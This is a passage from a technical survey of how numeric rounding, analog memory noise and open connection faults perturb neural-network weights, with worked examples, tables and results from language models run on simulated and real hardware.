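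They checked these bounds on small networks, using 32-bit arithmetic and treating 64-bit results as exact. The true backward error is too hard to compute, so they used a linear approximation. For random one-layer networks with only positive weights, the $\sqrt n$ bound followed the measured error almost exactly. For weights averaging zero, it overestimated the error, and the constant bound did better. They then trained two networks to classify images of clothing and measured the errors on ten test images throughout training. The constant bound was again closest to the measurements. These experiments set $\lambda = 1$, at which the probability formula gives a negative number, so the $\sqrt n$ curves guarantee nothing and are useful mainly as a description of typical errors.

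Theorem 2 supports the idea that rounding changes weights in proportion to their size, but it doesn't justify the other assumptions of the noise model. The equivalent weight errors depend on the input $x$, so each input has its own set of faulty weights. The errors are also not independent, because both weights in the two-input example share the factor $1+\delta_3$. Finally, the theorem limits the size of the errors but doesn't give their variance.

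*Spec2Weights* (2026) uses the same bounds to certify a network's decisions. It calculates the largest possible error in each unit's output layer by layer, adding new rounding errors to those from earlier layers. If the exact output clears the decision threshold by more than the largest possible final error, the 32-bit network makes the same decision as the exact one, regardless of the order in which the hardware adds the products. The guarantee fails if the hardware switches to a lower precision without warning, as some matrix units do.

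Low precision also makes the worst-case bound useless for all but small numbers of inputs. With three fraction bits, $u$ is 1/16, so $nu$ reaches 1 at only 16 inputs. Hardware designers avoid the problem by keeping the sums precise. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes how the company's Blackwell chips multiply numbers with as few as four bits but add the products in 32-bit precision. Nearly all of the error then comes from storing the weights and signals in so few bits.

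### Eight-bit and four-bit formats

Large language models now run with eight or four bits per weight, and four-bit floating point is used to both train and run them, according to *Search Your Block Floating Point Scales!* (2026). NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in four-bit arithmetic, with results close to those of an eight-bit version.

The bound $u$ follows directly from the number of fraction bits. For the typical error, Al-Rikabi and Renczes (2024), in *Floating-Point Quantization Analysis of Multi-Layer Perceptron Artificial Neural Networks*, use an approximation from signal processing in which the mean squared rounding error is

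$$0.18 \times 2^{-2p}$$

times the mean squared value of the number, where $p = t+1$ counts the leading 1 that the format doesn't need to store. The constant comes out right if the weights spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The error in $m$ then has variance $2^{-2t}/12$, the average of $1/m^2$ is 0.54, and the product of the two is $0.18 \times 2^{-2p}$. With three fraction bits, the square root is 2.65%.

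| Format | Stored fraction bits | Bound $u$ | Typical relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 23 | 0.000006% | 0.0000025% |
| bfloat16 (16-bit) | 7 | 0.39% | 0.17% |
| E4M3 (8-bit) | 3 | 6.25% | 2.65% |
| E5M2 (8-bit) | 2 | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| E2M1 (4-bit) | 1 | 25% | 10.6% |

E5M2, the other format in the eight-bit standard, has one more exponent bit and one fewer fraction bit than E4M3. This raises the largest value it can represent to 57,344, compared with 448 for E4M3. As long as the weights stay within the format's normal range, multiplicative noise with a $\sigma$ of 2.65% for E4M3 or 5.3% for E5M2 describes the average size of the rounding errors well.

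The description fails for the four-bit format E2M1, which can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Between 1 and 6, the relative error is at most 20%, as when 5 rounds to 4 or 6. Magnitudes below 0.25 round to zero, and those just above 0.25 round to 0.5, which nearly doubles them. The largest magnitude is only 12 times the smallest nonzero one, a range far too narrow for the weights of a whole layer.

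Designers therefore divide the weights into small blocks and give each block a scale factor. In an ordinary floating-point format every number has its own private exponent, as *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) puts it, while in a block format the numbers share most of their range through the common scale. Two versions are in wide use:

- MXFP4, which Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, define, gives every 32 weights one scale, which must be a power of two. It takes 4.25 bits per weight.
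- NVFP4, NVIDIA's own format, gives every 16 weights a scale in E4M3, and the whole matrix another scale in 32 bits. It takes 4.5 bits per weight.

Suppose the largest weight in an NVFP4 block is 0.12. Ignoring the rounding of the scale itself, the scale is 0.12 / 6 = 0.02, since 6 is the largest four-bit value. A weight of 0.052 becomes 2.6, rounds to 3 and is decoded as 0.06, an error of 15%. A weight of 0.004 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. If the largest weight in the block were 0.03 instead, the scale would be 0.005, and the same weight of 0.004 would become 0.8, round to 1 and be decoded as 0.005.

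The relative error of a weight depends on the other weights in its block, which the multiplicative model doesn't account for. In NVFP4, a weight rounds to zero if it is less than 1/24 of the largest weight in its block. NVIDIA encountered this dependence during training. The forward pass groups the weight matrix into blocks along its rows, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients, groups it along its columns. The same weight can therefore round to two different values, so the gradient is computed for a slightly different network from the one that produced the output. NVIDIA solves this by scaling the weights in 16-by-16 squares, which are the same in both directions.

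Rounding the scale also changes the grid of available values for all 16 weights in a block. *Four Over Six* (2025) lists this rounding as one of the two sources of error in NVFP4, along with the rounding of the individual values. The weights don't quite share a percentage error, because NVIDIA's procedure divides them by the rounded scale and later multiplies by the same number.

MXFP4's power-of-two scales can also distort the largest weight in a block. The standard's rule scales that weight to between 4 and 8, but the format's maximum is 6. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026), from Meta, gives the example of a value that scales to 7.6 and is clipped to 6, an error of 21%. With a scale twice as large, the value would become 3.8 and round to 4, an error of 5.3%. Clipping does more harm than the loss of a tiny weight because it affects the largest number in the block.

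Among 16 Gaussian weights, the largest is typically about 2.1 standard deviations from zero. Four-bit rounding disconnects the weights smaller than 1/24 of the largest, which are about 7% of the total. These weights account for some 70% of the average squared relative error $b^2$, nearly the same share as in Sum's experiment, but for only about 2% of the squared error in the weights. The average $b^2$ is about 0.1, and multiplicative noise with that variance would overstate the squared weight error about tenfold. A $\sigma$ of about 10%, close to the entry for E2M1 in the table, gives the right squared error. It is therefore much better to set $\sigma^2$ to the mean squared error divided by the mean squared weight than to the variance of the relative errors.

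Real data can be less favourable than Gaussian data. In two language models with 8 billion parameters, the Meta researchers found that four-bit rounding set 20% of the signals between layers to zero with blocks of 32, and 13% with blocks of 16. Those signals contain a few very large values, each of which raises the threshold below which values in its block are rounded to zero.

In the extreme case, a block's scale rounds to zero and every value in the block becomes zero. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) describes this failure in NVFP4 for attention probabilities, which are signals inside a language model rather than weights. NVFP4's second scale makes the failure very unlikely for weights, so a block becomes zero only if its largest weight is less than about 1/459,000 of the largest weight in the matrix. It can't happen in MXFP4, whose scale format has no zero. When it does happen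 to weights, all 16 connections in the block fail together, and a model with independent faults would badly underestimate the chance of that.

### Deterministic and stochastic rounding

Rounding to the nearest value is deterministic. The weight 0.1 becomes 0.1015625 in E4M3 every time and on every chip. In Sum's framework, the conditional probability $P(\tilde w \mid w)$ therefore assigns probability 1 to a single value, and averaging over many chips changes nothing. A designer can measure how much rounding degrades the network's performance by rounding the weights and testing the network.

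Treating rounding as random makes sense when the designer doesn't yet know the weights or doesn't want to track millions of roundings individually. Al-Rikabi and Renczes acknowledge that rounding is deterministic, but they treat the rounding of each operation as an independent random error and add up the variances through the network. They calculate the rounding errors of the weights exactly and correct for them, since those errors are known once training ends.

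*Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro, 2026) explains that methods such as AdaRound choose whether to round each stored weight up or down so as to do the least damage to the network's output. This is possible only because the rounding errors are known and not really random.

Because ordinary rounding is deterministic, its errors can also accumulate in one direction. Suppose a running sum has three fraction bits and has reached 16, where the next larger value is 18. Adding 0.875 gives 16.875, which rounds back to 16, so the sum stays at 16 however many more terms of 0.875 follow. The $\sqrt n$ bound fails here because it requires errors that average zero, and these all have the same sign. *Implementation and Standardization of Stochastic Rounding* calls the zero-average assumption "often satisfied" for ordinary rounding.

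Stochastic rounding makes the assumption true. It picks one of the two neighbouring values at random, and the closer one is more likely. If $x$ lies between neighbours $a$ and $c$, the result is

$$\mathrm{SR}(x) = \begin{cases} c & \text{with probability } \dfrac{x-a}{c-a} \\[2mm] a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and its average is exactly $x$. In the running sum, 16.875 becomes 18 with a probability of 44% and 16 otherwise, so on average the sum grows by 0.875, as it should. The idea dates from the 1950s, according to Croci, Fasi and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Rounding*. Connolly, Higham and Mary (2021), in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis*, proved that its errors have mean zero whatever the earlier errors were, which is what the $\sqrt n$ bound requires. El Arar, Fasi and colleagues (2026), in *What is New in Stochastic Rounding*, report growing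 use in large low-precision computations for this reason.

Stochastic rounding can be off by almost a whole step $\Delta$, compared with at most half a step for rounding to nearest, so $2u$ replaces $u$ in the error bounds. The mean squared error also doubles, from $\Delta^2/12$ to $\Delta^2/6$, if the numbers are spread evenly between steps.

Stochastic rounding of weights gives $b$ a mean of exactly zero for every weight, as the multiplicative model assumes, but the variance of $b$ depends heavily on the weight. On the four-bit grid, a scaled weight of 0.3 becomes 0.5 with a probability of 60% and zero otherwise, which gives $b$ a variance of 0.67. A scaled weight of 0.01 becomes 0.5 with a probability of 2% and zero otherwise, so the connection is usually open but occasionally has 50 times its intended strength, and the variance of $b$ is 49.

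NVIDIA uses stochastic rounding only for the gradients in four-bit training, where the bias of ordinary rounding hurts convergence. It rounds weights and forward signals to the nearest value, as ordinary rounding does, because keeping errors small matters more in a forward pass than keeping them unbiased. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports the same choice. However, Chatelain and de Oliveira Castro found that stochastic rounding can do better inside long sums. They simulated a small language model, DistilGPT-2, with six significant bits in the operations of one type of layer, whose longest sums have 3,072 terms. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 15% with stochastic rounding and by 121% with ordinary rounding. In the final layer, which produces the scores for the next word, ordinary rounding did better. Few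 designers can use this finding yet, because ordinary processors don't offer stochastic rounding, and the AI chips that do, from Graphcore, Amazon and NVIDIA, support it only for certain formats and operations.

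## Analog memory devices as a source of weight noise

Analog memory adds errors that differ from chip to chip and change over time, whereas rounding changes a weight the same way on every chip. An analog chip stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell, a measure of how easily current flows through it. Conductance varies continuously, so the chip doesn't have to round the weight, but it can't set the conductance exactly or keep it constant. Most of the resulting errors grow with the weight, but much less than proportionally.

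### How a cell stores and multiplies

By Ohm's law, a cell with conductance $G$ passes a current $GV$ under a voltage $V$, which is already a multiplication. Designers arrange the cells in a grid called a crossbar. Each row carries one input signal as a voltage, and each column collects the currents of its cells on a shared wire:

$$I_i = \sum_j G_{ij} V_j$$

The current $I_i$ is the weighted sum for unit $i$, and the chip computes it in one step without moving any weights. Converters turn the digital inputs into voltages and the currents back into digital values.

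The cells come in several types. In phase-change memory, heat switches a layer of material between a low-conductance amorphous state and a high-conductance crystalline state (*Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices*). In resistive memory, voltage pulses form or break a conductive filament between two electrodes. *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (Rudge, Izzo and colleagues, 2025) calls both types memristors, which are resistors whose resistance depends on the voltages previously applied to them.

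A conductance can't be negative, so chips usually store a weight as the difference between the conductances of two cells. *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (Rasch, Mackin and colleagues, 2023) assumes that a positive weight sets the first cell and leaves the second at zero, and that a negative weight does the reverse. The largest weight in magnitude in each column gets the maximum conductance $g_{\max}$, and the others get proportionally less. If the conductance of the cell that holds the weight is off by a relative error $\delta$, the weight becomes $(1+\delta)w$, as in the multiplicative model.

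Some designs use a single cell with an offset instead. Yousuf, Glasmann and colleagues (2026), in *XBTorch*, give the general formula. For weights between −1 and 1 and conductances between 0 and $g_{\max}$, it reduces to

$$G = \frac{w+1}{2}\, g_{\max}$$

The same relative error in $G$ now gives $\tilde w = w + (1+w)\delta$. The error is $\delta$ for a weight of 0, $2\delta$ for a weight of 1, and zero for a weight of −1. Even an error proportional to the conductance therefore fits the multiplicative model only if the chip stores weights as pairs.

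### Programming error

To program a cell, the chip applies a pulse, reads the conductance, and repeats until the value is close to the target. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025), in *Analog Foundation Models*, point out that this loop corrects most of the variation between devices. The remaining error, called programming error, stays in the weight until the chip writes the cell again. On the 64-core phase-change chip that supplied their noise model, programming error is the largest source of weight noise.

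Rasch and colleagues use a formula fitted to measurements of phase-change cells. With $x = g/g_{\max}$, the standard deviation of the programming error in microsiemens (µS), the unit of conductance, is

$$\sigma_P = 0.263 + 1.965\,x - 1.173\,x^2$$

The table compares it with additive and multiplicative noise of the same total squared error. The weights are Gaussian with a standard deviation of $0.246\,g_{\max}$, the distribution Rasch and colleagues use to test their crossbar.

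| Conductance ($x$) | Measured error (µS) | Additive noise (µS) | Multiplicative noise (µS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 0.61 | 2.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 1.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.025 |

The error is between constant and proportional to conductance, but closer to constant. It grows less than fourfold as conductance rises from 1% to 100% of the maximum. The relative error is therefore much larger in small weights. It is 4 times as large at a tenth of the maximum conductance as at the maximum, and 27 times as large at a hundredth. The additive model is off by at most a factor of about 2.2 in this table, whereas the multiplicative model is too low by a factor of 11 in the last row. The multiplicative model underestimates the error of every weight below $x = 0.3$, which is 78% of them.

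Very small weights also break the assumption that $b$ averages zero. A conductance can't be negative, so Rasch and colleagues replace any negative value with zero. A weight whose target is close to zero is then disconnected about half the time and much too large otherwise, so on average it is larger than its target.

In one standard test, the output of a crossbar has an error of about 15% before drift, roughly as much as four-bit fixed-point rounding would cause. This error includes read noise and converter errors, so the multiplicative $\sigma$ that matches programming error alone is at most about 15%.

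### Read noise

Two readings of the same cell give slightly different currents. According to the standard physics in Trejo Pizzo (2025), in *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks*, the thermal part of this noise grows with the square root of the conductance. Flicker noise, which is strongest at low frequencies, grows in proportion to the current. Rasch and colleagues use a measured formula for phase-change cells that includes the growth of the noise over time:

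$$\sigma_{\text{read}} = 0.0088\, x^{0.35}\, g_{\max} \sqrt{\ln\frac{t+T}{2T}}$$

Here $t$ is the time since programming and $T$ is the duration of one reading, 250 nanoseconds. The exponent of 0.35 is again closer to 0, which would mean constant noise, than to 1, which would mean noise proportional to the conductance. Below $x = 0.008$, a cap makes the noise proportional to the conductance. After an hour, the noise is 4.2% of the conductance in a cell at the maximum conductance and 19% in a cell at a tenth of the maximum. It then grows very slowly, reaching 5.0% after a year in the cell at the maximum.

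Much of this noise changes so slowly that it acts as a fixed error during a test. Rasch and colleagues draw the slow part once for the whole test set and redraw only the fast part at every multiplication. The fast part has a standard deviation of 1.75% for a weight at the maximum, and its variance grows in proportion to the weight. Rudge and colleagues report average read noise of about 2% for phase-change cells and 1% for resistive ones, but the relative errors of small weights are much larger.

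A chip can average out the fast part of the noise by repeating the calculation. Storing each weight in several cells also reduces programming error, because averaging $n$ independent errors divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt n$. Rudge and colleagues simulated a small network that steers a spacecraft, and found that using eight cells per weight reduced its loss from about 0.14 to 0.07. Their loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the network's commands and the ideal ones, which grows with the square of the error when errors are small. If independent cell noise were the only source of loss, eight cells should therefore have reduced it roughly eightfold. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from the converters and from a short training run, which extra cells don't fix.

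### Drift and the variation between devices

A phase-change cell loses conductance after programming as its material relaxes. Rasch and colleagues describe the loss with a power law,

$$g(t) = g(0)\left(\frac{t+t_0}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}, \qquad t_0 = 20 \text{ seconds}$$

where the drift exponent $\nu$ differs from cell to cell. This is variation between devices that careful programming can't remove, because it appears only later. For cells above a third of the maximum conductance, $\nu$ has a mean of 0.049 and a standard deviation of 0.008. For a cell at a tenth of the maximum, the mean is 0.060 and the standard deviation 0.023. The formula gives these values:

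| Time since programming | Above a third of maximum: conductance left | Spread between cells | At a tenth of maximum: conductance left | Spread between cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 78% | 4% | 73% | 12% |
| 1 day | 66% | 7% | 60% | 19% |
| 1 year | 50% | 11% | 42% | 33% |

Drift multiplies each weight by a factor, so it looks like a perfect case for the multiplicative model. But the factors have a mean well below 1, and most of each factor is common to all the cells. It helps to split the factor for cell $i$ into two parts,

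$$\tilde w_i = c\,(1+b_i)\,w_i$$

where $c$ is the shared loss and $b_i$ the cell's own deviation from it. Take the single unit of weight 1 and the ten units of weight 0.1 again, and suppose that every cell is above a third of the maximum. After a day, $c = 0.66$, so both networks output 0.66 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.11. Spreading the output over ten weights doesn't help at all.

Multiplying the output by $1/c$, about 1.5, removes this error. The chip can measure $c$ by running a few known inputs right after programming and again just before use, then comparing the total size of the outputs. Rasch and colleagues apply one such correction to all columns. The individual deviations remain, with a variance of about 0.0045, but they average out, so the output variance is 0.0045 for the single unit and 0.00045 for the ten.

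The multiplicative model omits two errors that remain after the correction. Cells programmed to a tenth of the maximum conductance lose a larger fraction of their conductance than strong cells do, so after a day they are still about 9% too weak by comparison. The correction also amplifies read noise, which is assumed not to shrink as the conductance drifts. For a cell programmed to the maximum, read noise rises from 4.5% of the original conductance to 6.7% of what is left.

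Storing each weight in a single cell with an offset makes drift much harder to correct. If the chip still subtracts the original offset, the weight $w$ becomes $cw - (1-c)$, so with $c = 0.66$ every weight is scaled by 0.66 and then shifted down by 0.34. A reference column of cells that drift in the same way can cancel the shift. But *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) notes that noise in the reference then produces an error that all the columns share.

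Resistive memory drifts less than phase-change memory. In the spacecraft simulation, the network's loss doubled after 48 hours on phase-change cells and rose by a factor of 1.5 on resistive ones.

### Eleven networks with and without retraining

Rasch and colleagues combined these errors with eight-bit converters, noise at the crossbar outputs and voltage losses in the wires, then simulated eleven networks with 0.3 million to 108 million parameters. The networks included convolutional networks for images, recurrent networks for speech and text, and two transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The researchers tested each network with its original weights and again after hardware-aware retraining, which exposes the network to simulated hardware errors as it learns. The table lists the test errors of five networks, in per cent.

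| Network and task | Software | Original weights, 1 hour | Original weights, 1 year | Retrained, 1 hour | Retrained, 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, images | 23.9 | 36.5 | 46.3 | 24.8 | 27.2 |
| DenseNet-121, images | 25.6 | 35.6 | 53.7 | 27.0 | 30.9 |
| WideResNet-16, small images | 20.0 | 25.1 | 30.6 | 19.8 | 21.1 |
| LSTM, text | 72.9 | 73.1 | 73.5 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| RNN-T, speech | 11.8 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 12.4 | 12.8 |

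To compare different tasks, Rasch and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that 100% is the software result and 0% is guessing. Across all eleven networks, the average shortfall after an hour was 11.3% with the original weights and 1.1% after retraining. Five of the retrained networks came within 1% of software. Recurrent networks hardly needed retraining, while the large image networks gained much more from it but still fell short of software by more than 1%.

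More weight error doesn't always make a network's results worse. With its original weights, the speech network RNN-T had an output error of 18.9% one second after programming but 12.3% an hour later. Rasch and colleagues explain that drift had shrunk the weights, so the outputs fitted better into the converters' fixed range.

Earlier studies mostly injected additive or multiplicative Gaussian noise during training. Rasch and colleagues rejected generic additive noise because programming errors depend on the conductance. They drew the noise from formulas based on device measurements and generally got better networks, even when they tested them with a model of resistive memory. But for language models, Büchel and colleagues found that additive noise scaled to the largest weight in each column worked best. Programming error is closer to constant than to proportional, which may explain why additive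 noise can do well.

Rasch and colleagues increased one source of error at a time until the total crossbar error rose from 15% to 20%, and found that noise at the inputs or outputs reduced accuracy far more than weight noise did. Tolerance of weight noise also varied between networks. The image network ResNet-18 lost a further 1% of its accuracy when all phase-change noise was 1.2 times the measured level, while the LSTM lost that much only at 3.3 times. These results come from simulations with Gaussian errors, and Rasch and colleagues say that those for the larger networks still need checking on real chips.

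### Language models on analog hardware

Real chips have so far run fairly small language networks. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* reports a speech network with 45 million weights in more than 140 million phase-change cells, about three per weight. Mackin and Rasch, in *Demonstration of transformer based ALBERT model*, put 7.1 million weights into 28.3 million cells, four per weight, and came within 1.8% of software accuracy on average over seven language tasks. Averaging over several cells per weight must explain part of this success.

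For larger models, researchers simulate the hardware or run only part of the calculation on it. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier tests stopped at models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Two studies from November 2026 use larger models. Karfakis and Gupta simulate models of up to 14 billion parameters. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues run the main matrix multiplications of 8-billion-parameter models on a cluster of 16 flash-memory chips and do the rest of the calculation digitally.

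| Model | Hardware errors | Test | Intact | With errors | After treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Phase-change programming error | Nine benchmarks | 45.5% | 35.7% | 40.9% (retrained) |
| Phi-3-mini | Phase-change programming error | Nine benchmarks | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% (retrained) |
| Llama-3 8B | Flash, $\sigma = 0.15$ | School mathematics | 74.8% | 51.2% | – |
| LLaDA-8B | Flash, $\sigma = 0.15$ | School mathematics | 70.2% | 62.8% | – |
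| Phi-4, 14B | Resistive memory after one day, six-bit converters | Four benchmarks | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% (rotated weights) |

The Phi-4 result of 27.0% is close to guessing, though the coarse converters contribute to it. Size alone therefore doesn't protect a model. Multi-step tasks lose the most accuracy. In tests by Büchel and colleagues, Phi-3-mini's score on school mathematics fell from 79.9% to an average of 58.5% over ten random draws of the noise, each equivalent to a differently programmed chip. The standard deviation across draws was 8.1 points. Retraining on 20 billion tokens of text raised the average to 71.4% and cut the standard deviation to 1.0. Noise also reduced the share of harmful prompts that the original Phi-3-mini refused from 82% to 73%, though the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B rose slightly.

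Llama-3 writes from left to right, so an early wrong word influences everything after it. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills in the words it is most confident about first. Feng and colleagues attribute LLaDA's smaller loss to its committing to uncertain words later. They ruled out the explanation that noise averages out over many rounds, because redrawing the weight errors each round gave no systematic advantage over keeping them fixed.

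### How well the multiplicative model fits

Feng and colleagues use the multiplicative model in their large simulations. They start from a standard deviation of $k|w| + b_0$, where $b_0$ is a constant floor, and then set $b_0$ to zero. Their calibrated noise model matches the histogram of measured output errors very closely. But that model also contains bias and converter terms, and a histogram of output errors can't show whether the small weights have the right share of the noise. The match is therefore weak evidence for dropping the floor.

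Rescaling the weights is a better test of whether the noise is multiplicative, because it leaves the relative error unchanged under multiplicative noise but changes it on analog cells. Büchel and colleagues found that clipping the largest weights during training improved robustness more than injecting noise did. Clipping allows the smaller weights to be mapped to higher conductances, where the relative error is lower. Splitting large matrices over several crossbars, each with its own scale, raised the original Phi-3-mini's average score under noise by 1.76 points without retraining.

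Rotating the weights, the method that rescued Phi-4, works for a similar reason. Karfakis and Gupta multiply each weight matrix by fixed orthogonal matrices, which mix the weights so that no single one is very large, and then undo the rotation digitally. In two models, this reduced the ratio of the largest weights to typical ones by a factor of 2.5 to 2.9 and substantially reduced the output error from device noise. A rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so if the noise were multiplicative, the total squared weight error would also stay the same, and much of this benefit would be hard to explain.

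Independence is a reasonable assumption for programming error and for the spread in drift, but not for shared drift, errors in a reference column or voltage losses in the wires, since those losses depend on all the currents in a column. A single value of $\sigma$ also doesn't show where in a network noise does the most harm. Rahman and Qian found in *Attention Under Attack* that the layers of pretrained transformers most sensitive to analog noise are those that compute the query, key and value signals, which determine how words influence each other.

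With a suitable $\sigma$, the multiplicative model can still match the total squared weight error of a given network on a given chip, but it is misleading when used to choose the weights. Suppose a column stores either one weight of 1 or ten weights of 0.1. In both cases it also stores another weight of 1, whose input is zero, so the ten small weights sit at a tenth of the maximum conductance. The multiplicative model predicts that replacing the single weight with the ten small ones cuts the output variance tenfold, but with the measured programming error the variance rises by a factor of 1.8. If the column holds only the ten equal weights, the chip can store them all at the maximum conductance, and the variance does fall tenfold.

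## Open weight faults: what the model says and what causes them

An open weight fault removes a connection altogether, whereas rounding and analog noise leave most weights close to their intended values. The name comes from the open circuit, a break in a wire that stops the current. The fault model multiplies each weight by a random switch:

$$\tilde w = \beta w, \qquad \beta = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

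The probability $p$ is the open fault rate, which Wang and colleagues take to be the same for every connection.

The faulty weight has mean $(1-p)w$ and variance $p(1-p)w^2$. Open faults therefore shrink the weights on average, unlike multiplicative noise. At $p = 0.1$, a weight of 1 averages 0.9, although each copy is either 1 or 0. An open fault doesn't change a weight of zero and never reverses a weight's sign.

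When both faults are present, a weight $w$ becomes $(1+b)\beta w$, with variance $(1-p)(p+\sigma^2)w^2$. If $p$ and $\sigma^2$ are both 0.01, the two faults contribute equally to this variance. The noise changes almost every weight, typically by about 10%, while the open faults set about one weight in 100 to zero and leave the rest unchanged.

### Single and multiple faults

Each of a network's $M$ connections is either open or intact, so there are $2^M$ possible fault patterns. If the faults are independent, a particular pattern with $k$ open connections has probability $p^k(1-p)^{M-k}$.

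Some of the early work assumed at most one fault at a time, which leaves only $M+1$ fault patterns. Segee's network, for example, could lose any one weight without performing worse, and Kulakov and colleagues cite a derivation of the minimum redundancy a network needs to tolerate any one fault. Engineers who test digital chips often make the same assumption, because a set of tests that detects each fault on its own usually detects combinations of faults too.

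A network that tolerates each fault on its own may not tolerate several at once. Suppose the network with ten weights of 0.1 works properly as long as its output stays above 0.85. It still works after losing any one connection, which leaves an output of 0.9, but not after losing any two, which leaves 0.8.

The single-fault assumption is reasonable only if $Mp$, the expected number of open connections, is far below 1. With ten connections and $p = 0.01$, the network has no open connections 90.4% of the time, one 9.1% of the time, and two or more 0.4% of the time. With 1,000 connections and the same $p$, about ten are open on average, and the chance of having at most one is 0.05%. For the assumption to be reasonable in a network with a million weights, $p$ would have to be well below one in a million.

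Checking every fault pattern is also impossible for all but tiny networks. A network with 1,000 connections has 1,000 possible single faults, 499,500 possible pairs and about $10^{301}$ patterns in total. Researchers therefore either sample patterns at random or derive the average error directly from $p$.

### Node faults, stuck-high faults and deliberate removal

A node fault disables a whole unit, so all its outgoing connections fail together. If a hidden unit feeds ten outputs and the node fault rate is 1%, all ten connections fail in one chip in 100. With independent open faults at the same rate, the chance of losing all ten is $10^{-20}$.

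In a network with a single output, however, losing a hidden unit has the same effect as losing its output weight, because both remove only the term $w_j a_j(x)$ from the sum. In *Fault and Noise Tolerance in the Incremental Extreme Learning Machine*, Leung, Leung and Wong (2019) treat a broken link between a hidden unit and the output as a node fault. They multiply the unit's signal by a random factor of 0 or 1, whereas Wang and colleagues multiply the weight by it. The product is the same, so formulas derived for one fault also hold for the other. Sum's example of dying hidden units is therefore also an example of open weight faults.

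Breaking all the connections into a unit is different from losing the unit. The hidden units of Leung and colleagues compute $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If every incoming connection is open and the constant is zero, the unit outputs 0.5 for every input, and its outgoing weights still pass this value on.

A stuck-high fault fixes a weight at the top of its range, $w_{\max}$, whatever its intended value $w$. The error, $w_{\max} - w$, is largest for weights that should be small or negative, whereas the error from an open fault is largest for large weights.

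Pruning sets weights to zero just as open faults do, but the designer chooses which ones and can retrain the rest. If the weights are Gaussian with mean zero, zeroing a random 10% of them removes 10% of the sum of squared weights on average, while choosing the 10% smallest in magnitude removes only 0.05%. Rounding small weights to zero is therefore closer to pruning than to random open faults.

The random switches are deliberate in DropConnect, a training method. It draws new ones at every training step and restores all the connections once training ends.

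### Broken connections and stuck cells

The simplest cause is a missing contact. *Double-Barrier Memristive Devices for Unsupervised Learning and Pattern Recognition* gives the example of memory cells that aren't properly connected in the final metallization step, when the factory lays down the metal wiring. In networks spread over many processors, a connection can also fail because the message carrying its signal is lost. Kulakov and colleagues describe SpiNNaker, a large machine for simulating neural networks, whose communication system drops messages that it can't forward. The connection is open for the dropped message but may work again for the next.

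A resistive memory cell can become stuck in its low-conductance, or off, state. SET pulses build up the cell's conductive filament, and RESET pulses break it. If the filament is made of oxygen vacancies, which are gaps left by missing oxygen atoms, too strong a RESET can pull the vacancies back irreversibly. According to *Locally rewritable codes for resistive memories* (2016), this leaves the cell permanently off, while a filament that has grown too wide leaves it permanently on. *Resistive Neural Hardware Accelerators* (2021) attributes stuck-off cells to excessive current during RESET and stuck-on cells to excessive current during SET.

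Some cells are stuck when they leave the factory. A new cell needs an initial voltage treatment, called forming, to create its filament. *RRAM defect modeling and failure analysis based on march test* (鄭, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports cells with too much forming on a 4-megabit hafnium-oxide test chip, a defect that leads to stuck-at faults. Other cells become stuck as repeated writes wear them out. Trejo Pizzo lists an endurance of $10^6$ to $10^9$ write cycles for hafnium oxide, so a chip that keeps training its weights accumulates stuck cells much sooner than one that programs them once.

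A stuck-off cell still conducts slightly. In the simulations of *Application of Machine Learning for Correcting Defect-induced Neuromorphic Circuit Inference Errors* (2025), its conductance is 4.4 microsiemens, or 0.24% of a stuck-on cell's 1.8 millisiemens, so treating it as zero is harmless there. The approximation is worse for the titanium-oxide cells in *Hardware-aware Training Techniques for Improving Robustness of Ex-Situ Neural Network Transfer* (2023), where the simulated stuck-off cells have conductances between 10 and 100 microsiemens.

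Whether a stuck-off cell opens the connection also depends on how much of the weight it stores. *FTT-NAS* (2020) assumes that a cell holds the whole magnitude of a weight, so a stuck-off cell makes the weight zero. But some designs store only one bit per cell. If the cell for the 64s bit is stuck off, a weight of 100 (64 + 32 + 4) becomes 36, which is a large error but doesn't open the connection.

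### Bypassed multipliers

Designers can deliberately introduce open faults in digital chips. Many AI chips, including Google's TPU, multiply matrices with a systolic array, a grid of small multiplier units. Each unit multiplies its weight by an incoming signal, adds the product to a running sum from the unit above, and passes the new sum down. In *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2018) simulated a 256-by-256 grid in which some internal signals were permanently stuck at 0 or 1.

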